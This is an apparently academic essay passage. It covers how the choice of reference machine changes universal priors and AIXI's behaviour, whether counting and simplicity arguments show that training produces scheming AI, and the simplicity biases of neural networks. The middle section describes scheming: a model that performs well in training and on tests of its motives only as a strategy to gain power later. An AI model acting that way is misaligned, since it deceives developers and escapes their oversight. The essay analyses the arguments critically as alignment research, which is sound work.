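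A weak invariance bound still holds for a fixed policy. Changing the machine can lower each environment's weight by at most a factor of $2^c$, where $c$ is the translation constant, so the policy's score can fall by at most the same factor. But scores lie between 0 and 1, and even a constant of 10 bits allows a score of 0.9 to fall below 0.001. The ranking of policies by intelligence is graded *none* over the class of all universal machines.

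*Pareto optimality* doesn't depend on the choice of machine, but every policy has it, so it can't be used to identify good agents. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is. Suppose a rival does better than $\pi$ in some environment. Then there is a history after which the two policies act differently. Some computable environment reproduces that history and gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent then acts as $\pi$ does, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

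### Adding exploration

An agent that sometimes tries actions it considers bad can discover that its prior was wrong. In *Thompson sampling*, for example, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in a hundred comes from $\xi$ instead of $\nu_\pi$, so the agent will eventually deviate from $\pi$ if some of those draws favour deviating. A single positive reward after a deviation permanently rules out $\nu_\pi$.

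*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proved that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the optimal policy. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proved a similar result for AIQI, an agent that learns the values of actions directly instead of modelling the environment. AIQI eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of optimal if its prior gives the truth positive weight, a condition called *grain of truth*.

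These guarantees hold only in the limit, and they compare the agent with the best it can do from its current position. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap is optimal by this standard, since nothing it does makes a difference. To show that the agent's average loss compared with the best policy goes to zero, Leike therefore also assumes that the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes. Leike and Hutter describe a related agent, BayesExp, that has to take exploratory actions even when it knows they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

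Exploration makes the long-run result independent of the machine, but only in environments where mistakes are survivable. This makes it a poor solution for anyone worried about irreversible accidents. The dogmatic agent's refusal to experiment would be the right policy if the threat were real, and the agent cannot find out whether it is real without taking the risk.

### Ranking machines by how hard they are to emulate

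If some machine were the natural one, we could ignore the dogmatic prior as an artefact of a strange choice of machine. Müller tried to find such a machine, starting from the idea that unnatural machines, like the one with a million random bits built in, are hard to emulate.

Müller turned this into a random walk. Machine $C$ emulates machine $D$ through a prefix $x$ if $C$, given $x$ followed by any input $y$, does what $D$ does on $y$ alone. The walk starts at any universal machine, which is fed one random bit. What the machine does with the rest of its input defines another machine, and the walk moves there. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the walk had a *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities that another step leaves unchanged, the probability of each machine would measure how natural that machine is. We could then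 average the universal priors of all machines, weighted by these probabilities.

No such distribution exists. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, each of which emulates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches one. With the remaining probability, the walk returns to a fixed reference machine, which makes every machine in the chain universal. If the chances of leaving the chain at successive machines were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, a walk that entered it would have about a 58% chance of staying forever. The walk therefore drifts down the chain and never settles. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus because each emulates many slightly modified copies of itself.

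Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but there is a second obstacle. We can take a computable rule that swaps outputs, such as one that exchanges the string "0" with a particular string of a million random bits, and apply it to the output of every machine in the set. This doesn't change which machines emulate which, or through which prefixes, because emulation depends only on whether outputs match. But the million random bits are now as simple as "0" was before. The renamed set has an equally good stationary distribution, so we cannot use facts about emulation to determine which set is natural. This is the same problem as in the "Minnesotan" weather example, and Müller argues that any attempt to eliminate the choice of machine will run into it.

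### Requiring short interpreters

A more modest rule accepts a machine only if it has a short interpreter on some reference machine $U$, and perhaps only if $U$ also has a short interpreter on it. This rule has the circularity that Rathmanner and Hutter conceded, because one still has to choose $U$. Leike and Hutter's upper bounds on the interpreter lengths for their own constructions reveal another problem.

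| | Bits to run the bad machine on $U$ | Bits to run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | $K(U) + K(m) + O(1)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon) + O(1)$ | $\lceil \log_2 (1/\varepsilon) \rceil$ |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest interpreter for $U$ written in its own language, and $O(1)$ is a fixed number of bits. Under the indifference prior, an agent with a lifetime of a million steps needs a million-bit key. The bound for running $U$ on that machine is therefore a million bits, so a rule requiring short interpreters in both directions gives grounds to reject the machine.

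The dogmatic machine for a simple policy would probably pass a test based on translation length. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it can run $U$ with 7 extra bits. To simulate the dogmatic machine, $U$ needs an interpreter for itself, a description of the policy, which is very short for "always do nothing", and a few more bits. A rule strict enough to exclude this machine could also exclude most ordinary programming languages, which are tens of thousands of bits apart by the estimates of Bauwens and colleagues. Translation length is the right measure of closeness for a predictor, but machines that are close by this measure can still lead to different behaviour.

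### Averaging over all machines

If we cannot pick a machine, we could try using all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies a predictor that gives every universal machine some positive weight and averages their priors. The average is always the universal prior of some single machine, and conversely, every universal prior is such an average.

One direction is easy, since an average of averages is still an average. For the other direction, take any universal prior $\xi$ and any average $c$ over all the machines. Because $\xi$ includes every source that a program can approximate from below, it includes $c$, with a weight greater than some small $\delta$. Subtract that share and rescale what is left:

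$$\xi^{*} = \frac{\xi - \delta c}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi^{*} + \delta\, c .$$

The remainder $\xi^{*}$ is also a universal prior, so the equation on the right expresses $\xi$ as an average over all machines, with most of the weight on the machine for $\xi^{*}$. Any universal prior can be written this way, including the dogmatic prior. Choosing weights for the machines therefore leaves exactly as much freedom as choosing one machine. Müller had hoped to derive the weights from emulation, and Young's theorem shows that averaging achieves nothing without a reason of this kind to prefer particular weights.

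The average is still useful for learning from a dataset. Young shows that the predictor's total extra loss, compared with the program that generated the data, is at most $-\log_2$ of that program's weight, however large the dataset. The extra loss per item therefore goes to zero as the dataset grows. Updating the weights amounts to replacing the original machine with one that suits the data. But the predictor's actions don't affect these data, so the result doesn't help an agent that never tries the left door.

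### Agreeing on a machine, or giving up simplicity

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that no machine is simplest in an absolute sense. They propose that people agree on a *Schelling point*, an option that stands out enough for everyone to settle on it. Each person then supplies their background knowledge separately, as data $q$ that programs can look up. If $q$ includes the text of *Hamlet*, a program that needs the text can contain a pointer to it instead of a full copy. Similarly, $q$ can include an interpreter for each programming language the person knows, so programs don't have to contain their own.

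Their main theorem compares this predictor, $M^q$, with a rival predictor $\mu_p$ that runs on code $p$. Let $L$ be the *log loss*, the logarithm of one over the probability that a predictor gave to the data $x$. Then

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; I^q(p : x) + \text{constant},$$

where $I^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that access to $p$ saves in describing $x$ for someone who already has $q$. The constant depends only on the agreed machine. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code already contains information about the data that is missing from $q$, such as next year's sports results.

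This replaces the question of which hypotheses are simple with that of which are *accessible* to a particular person. It addresses the problem of choosing a language, but two people with different stores still have different priors. The theorem is also limited to log loss, which rewards hedging. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it fails for a predictor that must commit to a 0 or a 1 and is penalized for each mistake. On a sequence built in Putnam's way, such a predictor gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Agents have to commit to actions, so agreeing on a machine would settle what AIXI does but would not guarantee that it does well.

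*The Wrong Razor* (2026) proposes abandoning simplicity altogether. It argues that on any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that rules nothing out is a simplicity prior for some code, to within a factor of two. A standard construction gives a hypothesis with probability $w$ a codeword of $\lceil \log_2(1/w) \rceil$ bits. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lead to codewords of 1, 3 and 4 bits, whose weights of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.0625 are each more than half the original probability. If we swap the probabilities among the hypotheses, another code fits equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same observation and conclude that "simplicity" can describe any preference.

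*The Wrong Razor* proposes that an agent should instead prefer the correct policy with the greatest *weakness*, which is the number of further commitments still compatible with the policy. The paper proves that this choice is optimal if the requirements the agent has yet to meet are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. Renaming things doesn't change how many there are, so weakness is unaffected by the renaming that defeated Müller's attempt.

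But a count depends on what we treat as one thing. If we split one commitment into two finer ones, every policy compatible with it gains a point, and the ranking can change. The proposal addresses this by taking the agent's *embodiment* as given, which determines the possible commitments. For continuous cases, it uses a measure $\mu$ to weight each set of possibilities. The embodiment and the measure are both reference choices. They may be easier to defend than a choice of programming language, since an agent's body is a fact about the world, but someone still has to decide how to describe the body.

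### A theorem that holds on every machine

Another response is to keep only the conclusions that hold on every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) applies this rule to a theory based on the universal prior, counting as the theory's predictions only those that don't depend on the choice of machine. A theory of prediction keeps its long-run conclusions under this rule, such as the one about black ravens. The dogmatic prior shows that a theory of action would keep little.

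*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict. AIXI treats its own policy as separate from its environment, whereas an *embedded* agent has a prior over whole universes, each containing both a policy and an environment. It predicts its own actions along with its observations, so its choices can be evidence about the rest of the world. For example, if another agent runs similar code, deciding to cooperate is evidence that the other agent will cooperate too.

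How strong this evidence is depends on how closely the prior links the policy $\pi$ with the environment $\nu$. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link by comparing the weight of a universe $\lambda$ with the weights of its two parts:

$$S(\lambda) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)} \;\approx\; K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda) + \text{constant}.$$

If the prior treated the two as independent, $S$ would be zero for every universe. The theorem is that for every reference machine, and every way of encoding programs, actions and observations, $S$ has no upper bound across universes.

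To see how the proof works, suppose a policy and an environment both depend on the same patternless routine of 10,000 bits. Describing them together means specifying the routine once instead of twice, which saves about 10,000 bits, and a longer routine would save more. Changing the machine changes each of the three weights, and the total that normalises them, by at most a factor of $2^c$, so it changes $S$ by at most $4c$ bits. Since $S$ can grow without limit, a change of that size cannot make it bounded. The conclusion therefore survives a change of machine exactly, for the same reason that the randomness of an infinite sequence does.

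The shift of up to $4c$ still matters in particular cases. If $S$ is 50 bits for some agent and its opponent, another machine could make it zero or negative. The theorem guarantees that an embedded agent's prior links some policies with some environments, but the choice of machine can affect whether the prior links this agent with this opponent strongly enough to influence a decision.

The choice of machine matters again when Meulemans and colleagues turn from the prior's contents to the agent's behaviour. They consider agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions and optimises only the next one. Using a dogmatic prior, they construct a reference machine and a computable environment for which such an agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs. This disproved a 2023 conjecture that only exotic hypothesis classes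 would cause such a failure. Kim and Lee have since proved that Self-AIXI becomes $\varepsilon$-optimal in the long run without special assumptions. Both results can be right only if they concern different versions of the agent or different standards of success.

Embedding can make dogmatic beliefs worse. AIXI can believe that deviating from its policy *causes* a disaster. An embedded agent can also believe that deviating is *evidence* that it lives in a universe with low rewards, and avoid deviating for that reason alone. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and any environment, some such beliefs make that policy the agent's best response.

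## The argument that scheming goals are simpler or more numerous

Nobody can compute the universal prior or build AIXI, but similar reasoning about simplicity and weight appears in debates about systems that developers do train. Two such arguments are meant to show that training could easily produce an AI system that behaves well only as a strategy. One is based on the number of goals that would lead to this behaviour, and the other on how simple those goals are compared with others.

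Developers train a neural network by *gradient descent*, which makes many small changes to the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise its score, or *reward*. A network could earn a high reward because it has the goal its developers intended. It could also have some other goal, understand that it is in training, and perform well to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls this *scheming*. A schemer would also behave well on tests of its motives, so scheming could be hard to detect. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model is a schemer if it is goal-directed, somewhat better than human level, understands its situation, and comes out of standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks.

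### The two arguments

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in a game. The counting argument, as Carlsmith sets it out, runs roughly as follows.

1. To do well in training without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal. It could value coins in the current game, something that almost always coincides with them, or reward for its own sake.
2. A very wide range of long-term goals would make scheming worthwhile, and a schemer does well in training whichever of them it has.
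3. So among the possible models that do well in training, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The simplicity argument starts from the same freedom in a schemer's goal.

1. Among models that do well in training, training favours the simpler ones.
2. Because so many goals lead to scheming, the simplest of them is probably simpler than any goal that leads to good performance without scheming.
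3. Schemers and non-schemers are otherwise equally complex.
4. So training favours schemers.

Both arguments assume that scheming works as a strategy, which is uncertain. For example, training might keep changing a model's goals however well it performs, in which case the model would gain little by pretending to be aligned. Even if scheming works, each argument needs a reference choice. There are infinitely many possible goals, so "more" has no meaning until someone picks a *measure*, a rule that assigns a weight to each set of possibilities. Carlsmith acknowledges this in a footnote and uses "count" as loose shorthand. Calling a goal "simpler" likewise requires picking a way of writing goals down.

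### Three meanings of "simple"

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who has made both arguments, measures a network's simplicity by imagining its algorithm rewritten in a language such as Python and taking the length of the resulting program. Carlsmith calls this *rewriting simplicity*. It is close to Kolmogorov complexity, and it likewise depends on the choice of language up to a translation constant. It also assumes that the network implements something more abstract than its own arithmetic, since otherwise the shortest rewriting might be a copy of the network.

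Carlsmith suspects that many discussions of this kind assume that simplicity is objective and that every programming language measures it imperfectly. Different measures often agree, but Carlsmith does not want to rely on this assumption, and Müller's failed search for a natural machine is a good reason to avoid it.

*Parameter simplicity* is the number of parameters the network uses to encode an algorithm. Its definition doesn't depend on choosing a programming language. It also explains why training would favour simplicity, because the network can use parameters that one task doesn't need to earn reward on other tasks. Carlsmith leaves open how to measure it. The number would differ between network designs, but the design is a fact about the system, unlike the choice of Python, which depends on who is making the argument.

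People also call a hypothesis simple when they mean it is probable. If any of a thousand townspeople could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" might have a probability of one half, and so need one bit of evidence, while "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" needs several more. Carlsmith calls this *trivial simplicity*. In this sense, "training favours schemers because they are simple" means only that training favours schemers because it favours them. *The Wrong Razor* found that simplicity priors in general are empty in the same way, since we can construct a code to fit any prior.

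A related mistake is to confuse a set of goals with its members. Gas molecules in a box are far more likely to be spread evenly than to gather in one corner, but that doesn't make any particular even arrangement simple to describe. Likewise, training could be likely to reach some scheming goal even if every scheming goal were complicated.

### How much a simpler goal would save

Hubinger's 2022 version of the simplicity argument treats a model's complexity as the sum of the complexity of its world model, its procedure for finding good actions, and its goal. Only the goal differs between schemers and non-schemers, and Carlsmith estimated how much that could change the total.

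Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent concepts about as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes up at most about a million parameters. A schemer that did not need the concept of honesty would save at most about a millionth of the network's parameters.

A schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to understand honesty to pass as honest. Since both kinds of model already have the concept, the schemer can only be simpler in what it takes to turn an existing concept into a goal. Carlsmith pictures a database in which the goal is a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever is stored at a certain address. If the intended goal is at address 12,634 and reward is at 35,364, but some goal that leads to scheming is among the first hundred, the schemer's pointer is shorter.

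Suppose the model has $2^{50}$ concepts (about a million billion) that could serve as goals. There are $2^{50}$ different strings of 50 bits, so each concept can have its own 50-bit address, and an efficient encoding needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest non-scheming goal has an address of average length, and the schemer's address takes almost no bits, the schemer's address is at most about 50 bits shorter. At one parameter per bit, the difference is about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

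The estimate doesn't depend much on the number of concepts. Doubling it adds only one bit, and $2^{50}$ is already a thousand times the number of parameters. Its other assumptions are about the encoding:

- The network stores each concept once and points to it, instead of building the goal separately.
- Its addresses are about as short as they could be on average. Nothing forces a trained network to be this efficient.
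- The simplest non-scheming goal has an ordinary address. An efficient code can give rare items very long addresses, and this goal could be one of them.
- A bit of address costs one parameter.

Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on the picture of pointers at all, and offers the figure as a guide to intuition. Even if the figure is far off, the saving is a tiny share of the network. If the addresses were a hundred times longer than they need to be, the schemer would still save only 5,000 parameters out of a trillion.

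The effect of using a small share of the network depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters only because it frees parameters to earn reward, 50 parameters are negligible. But if training also favours simple models for their own sake, and each extra bit halves a model's chance of being the outcome, as under the universal prior, then being 50 bits shorter multiplies a model's odds by $2^{50}$. Carlsmith finds the first account more compelling and doesn't assume that probability falls with length in this way. Hubinger, as Carlsmith understands the argument, does assume something like it. Much of the disagreement over the simplicity argument is about how much each extra bit lowers a model's probability.

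Under rewriting simplicity, a gap of 50 bits cannot by itself show which goal is simpler, because it is smaller than most estimates of the translation constant. A model that has learned many programming languages could reduce that constant by pointing to an interpreter instead of containing a new one. But by Carlsmith's estimate, pointing to an interpreter would take about 50 bits, which is as large as the gap.

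### How the simplicity argument turns into a counting argument

The database also shows where a schemer's shorter pointer would come from. Suppose half of the $2^{50}$ concepts would lead to scheming if they became the goal, and about a thousand would lead to good performance without it. If the order of storage has nothing to do with scheming, we can treat it as a random shuffle. The first scheming goal will be at about address 2, and the first non-scheming goal at about address $2^{40}$. Ignoring the few bits needed to mark where an address ends, their lengths are about 1 bit and 40 bits. The difference of 39 bits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers of goals:

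$$\log_2 \frac{2^{49}}{2^{10}} = 39 .$$

On this picture, scheming goals have shorter addresses only because there are more of them. The result holds for nearly all storage orders, so we don't need to know which the network uses. But it depends on treating all orders as equally likely and on the list of concepts we started with.

A random order would also mean that if "maximise hydrogen" happened to have the shortest address, training on gold coins would produce a model that schemes for hydrogen, which never came up in training. Carlsmith, who gives this example, is sceptical of such predictions. A natural fix is to suppose that concepts important in training get short addresses. But the intended goal and reward matter more in training than almost anything else, so this fix reduces the schemer's advantage.

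Hubinger and co-authors have suggested that for a model trained only to predict text, minimising prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which would make scheming less likely. A critic in an online discussion argued that a goal's simplicity should be measured in terms of the model's own picture of the world. Developers might collect training text by taking every page that Reddit users linked to in a post with more than three upvotes, or they might use a much messier procedure. If the simplicity of the procedure counted, using the simpler one should make scheming considerably less likely, which the critic found very implausible.

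The premise that schemers and non-schemers are otherwise equally complex is also doubtful. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goal and keep checking for a chance to act on that goal. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

### Bertrand's paradox

Step 4 of the counting argument goes from "there are more schemers" to "we should expect a schemer". In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the blog AI Optimists, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that this step relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities, and their examples include a paradox that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published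 in 1889.

Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle of radius 1, and we draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? It is longer exactly when it passes less than 1/2 from the centre. There are at least three ways to treat all chords as equally likely.

- **By distance from the centre.** If every distance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, half of them are below 1/2. The answer is 1/2.
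- **By endpoints.** Turn the triangle so that one corner is at one end of the chord. The three corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end is on the arc opposite that corner. If every point on the circle is equally likely, the answer is 1/3.
- **By midpoint.** The chord is longer if its midpoint is inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. If every point inside the large circle is equally likely to be the midpoint, the answer is 1/4.

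All three descriptions cover the same chords and differ only in what they treat as equally likely. Nothing in the question favours one of them, as with the two vocabularies for the weather. The probability is graded *none* over the class of all such descriptions.

The counting argument has the same problem, because its result depends on which possibilities we spread probability evenly over. If we spread it over goals, nearly all of it goes to scheming. Carlsmith sorts the models that might do well in training into four classes: those with the intended goal, those with a goal that merely coincides with it in training, those that seek reward, and schemers. If we spread probability evenly over these classes, the probability of scheming is 1/4. If we spread it over just two possibilities, scheming and not scheming, the probability is 1/2.

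The paradox disappears once we know how someone draws the chord. If they spin a pointer twice to choose its endpoints on the circle, the answer is 1/3. The philosopher Michael Huemer generalises this by applying the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, but they argue that it wouldn't help the counting argument, because an AI system's goals don't explain its behaviour. In their view, a trained network has many habits that particular situations trigger, and a "goal" is our summary of them.

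Carlsmith replied that explicit goals can explain behaviour in an ordinary way. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and can see that the flight will get them there. That seems right for people, and could be right for a model that plans the same way. But it doesn't justify assigning equal probability to each goal. Even with Huemer's rule for where we may apply indifference, someone would still have to decide what counts as one goal.

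### Counting functions and counting programs

Belrose and Pope's other objection is a parody of the counting argument. There are more ways for a network to memorise its training examples and give wrong answers elsewhere than to learn the real pattern, so by the same logic networks should nearly always memorise.

Their example is a network trained on 992 problems of adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ ways to assign an answer to every problem. The network learned to add, even though among the assignments that get all 992 training problems right, the share that also gets more than half of the rest right is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero.

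Hubinger replied in the comments that the parody counts *functions*, meaning complete lists of answers, when we should count the programs that produce them. Suppose a program for the real pattern takes 1,000 bits, while a program that memorises takes 2,000 bits for its table of examples and another 500 bits to determine its other answers. Then there are $2^{500}$ programs that memorise and only one for the pattern.

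Among all files of 2,500 bits, $2^{1500}$ run the program for the pattern, because that program ignores everything after its first 1,000 bits, as a computer ignores comments in code. Only $2^{500}$ begin with the 2,000-bit table, so files that run the real pattern are $2^{1000}$ times as common as files that use the memorised table. Hubinger concludes that a properly constructed counting argument predicts that networks learn real patterns.

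Hubinger then applied the same method to scheming. Let $a$ be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal. Let $l$ be the number needed to specify only that the goal is a long-term one, and $b$ the number of further bits that determine which long-term goal it is. If we choose an endless string of bits by tossing a coin, the chance that it begins with the code for the intended goal is $2^{-a}$. The chance that it encodes some long-term goal is $2^{-l}$, because any further bits will do. So

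$$\frac{\text{weight of scheming goals}}{\text{weight of the intended goal}} = 2^{\,a-l}.$$

With $a = 40$, $l = 25$ and $b = 30$, each scheming goal takes 55 bits, so it is less simple than the intended goal, which takes 40. But together the scheming goals have $2^{15}$, or about 33,000, times the intended goal's weight. Hubinger's argument can therefore succeed even when the simplicity argument fails.

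One commenter objected that the formula includes only one way to do well without scheming, when a model could also pursue any of the many things highly correlated with reward. Hubinger accepted this and defended the formula as the simplest possible illustration.

One of the essay's two authors objected that this isn't indifference, since it gives exponentially more weight to short programs. Hubinger answered that the preference for short programs follows from each bit being equally likely to be 0 or 1. They are describing the same measure, which is even over strings of bits, but the choice of machine to read those strings determines how many of them lead to each goal.

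One possible machine reads any goal code beginning with 0 as the intended goal. If the code begins with 1, the machine discards the 1 and reads the rest as the original machine would. This adds at most one bit to the code for any goal, but the intended goal now has more than half of the total weight, and the scheming goals together have $2^{-26}$. The sign of $a - l$ is therefore graded *none* over all universal machines, for the same reason as the probability of Müller's string.

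Hubinger acknowledges the question of which machine to use, and proposes the one whose prior generalises most like real networks. This makes the choice partly empirical, but evidence about how networks generalise from data may not reveal how they encode goals, since the modified machine would treat all other data exactly as before. Carlsmith also notes that if training favours simple patterns because patterns in the world tend to be simple, this doesn't explain why it would favour simple goals, since there is no true goal for the model to discover.

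### Carlsmith's less exact version

Carlsmith had already rejected the inference that Belrose and Pope attack. He calls it the *strict* counting argument and compares it to the claim that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Both arguments leave out how strongly the building or training process selects among the possibilities. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and training a large model may take more than a million. But this only helps if the steps favour non-schemers, which they won't if both kinds of model get the same reward and nothing else in training favours either.

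Carlsmith relies instead on a *hazy* counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope answer that this argument also needs the principle of indifference, applied to an even vaguer set of "ways", and that the same reasoning would give substantial weight to models merely memorising their training data. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

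Carlsmith replied to the essay by defending the hazy argument with an analogy. Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant is equally likely, the probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91%. If every cuisine is equally likely, it is 33%. Carlsmith didn't choose between these, but said the probability should be high and that it would be strange to be confident Bob went elsewhere. The town also has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. If we then learned that Bob went golfing last week, we would still know little about his taste in food. Similarly, we can't infer that networks don't scheme from the fact that they don't memorise, unless the same preference explains both.

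Carlsmith also pointed out that the critics offer no replacement for indifference. If we know only that one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer, nearly everyone would give each of them a probability of roughly one in a thousand. This is a fair challenge, but in the town and in the restaurant story we already know what to count, because people and restaurants are separate things whatever language we use. Nobody has a comparable list of goals, so even if the parody doesn't refute the hazy argument, it is useful for showing that a natural-looking choice of what to count can give an answer that is almost as wrong as possible.

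### The versions that need no language

One part of the counting argument holds exactly under every encoding of goals. Reward depends only on what a model does, so models with very different goals earn the same reward if they act alike in training. Good performance alone therefore cannot rule out scheming. This conclusion doesn't rely on a measure, so it doesn't give a probability of scheming. Belrose and Pope's 0.1% and the "substantial weight" in Carlsmith's hazy argument are both further judgements.

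To give a probability of scheming, the argument would have to refer to the training process, just as the spinning pointer specifies how Bertrand's chord is chosen. Developers draw a network's initial parameters at random from a known distribution, so we could ask how often training from those parameters produces a schemer. One of the essay's authors accepts this distribution as the right measure, but wouldn't call the result a counting argument because it doesn't use indifference. Hubinger also accepts counting over a network's actual parameters, but thinks we don't understand them well enough to do it effectively. We would still have to define which networks count as schemers, but the choice of programming language would no longer matter.

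The version of the simplicity argument that needs no description language is about the number of parameters needed to represent a goal. Under Carlsmith's assumptions, a schemer's simpler goal frees about 50 parameters out of a trillion, far too few to affect reward noticeably. A larger effect would require training to favour short encodings of goals for their own sake, strongly enough to outweigh the disadvantage of the schemer's extra reasoning.

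## Whether a neural network fixes its own measure of simplicity

For a trained network, we may not need to choose a programming language. Every network has a fixed *architecture*, which determines how its parameters, or *weights*, produce behaviour. We can treat the weights as the program and the architecture as the machine that runs it. A behaviour is then simple if a large share of the possible weight settings produce it, just as the universal prior favours data that random programs often produce.

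### From weights to functions

The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network computes with them. If we draw the weights at random, from the distribution developers use to start training, each function $f$ has a definite probability:

$$P(f) = \Pr_{w}\,[\text{the network with weights } w \text{ computes } f].$$

Suppose an artificial neuron has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be $+1$ or $-1$, there are eight settings. Three of them compute "always 0", one computes "always 1", and the other four each compute a different function. Ten of the sixteen possible functions never appear. If the neuron also outputs 1 when the sum is exactly zero, "always 1" has three settings and "always 0" has one. The neuron's design determines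 how many settings compute each function, but a small change to the design can change which function is most common.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured $P(f)$ for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. The networks had ten layers and a hidden width of 40. The researchers drew the weights from a bell curve 100 million times. To estimate a function's complexity $K$, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied Lempel-Ziv compression.

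When the bell curve had a spread of 1, $P(f)$ fell roughly as $2^{-K(f)}$. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, so each level of complexity had about the same total probability. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but most draws produced complex ones. A slightly weaker bias toward simple functions is enough to cause this. If $P(f)$ fell as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total probability at each level would grow as $2^{0.2K}$, and functions with a complexity of 100 would together be about a million times as likely as those with a complexity near zero.

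Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training data, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. The networks with a spread of 1 did well when the target was simple, and those with a spread of 8 did much worse. Both did poorly on very complex targets. On two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights and more layers also made networks generalise worse.

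Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported an exponential bias towards simple functions in 2018, but they could not vary its strength, so some other property might have explained the networks' success. Mingard and colleagues could vary it because they used a different *activation function*, the rule each unit applies to its summed input. They used tanh, an S-shaped curve, instead of the earlier networks' ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

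The compression method and the order in which the 128 outputs are listed are both reference choices. A function that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, but the same function would look random in a shuffled order. $P(f)$ involves neither choice. The network's own measure of complexity is therefore $-\log_2 P(f)$, and its agreement with compressed length is an experimental finding. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results.

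### Architectures with other preferences

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a network that cause the bias. They drew random weights for many architectures, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by its frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

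Virtually all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as depth or weight size increased. Two common components, layer normalisation and residual connections, biased networks towards simpler functions, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, biased them towards more complex ones. The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was useless in practice.

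Depth has the opposite effect in some systems. In the London Institute's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), Thomas Fink describes a proof that in one exactly solvable layered model, more depth makes the probability of an output fall exponentially with its complexity. The effect of depth on a network's biases must therefore depend on what the layers compute.

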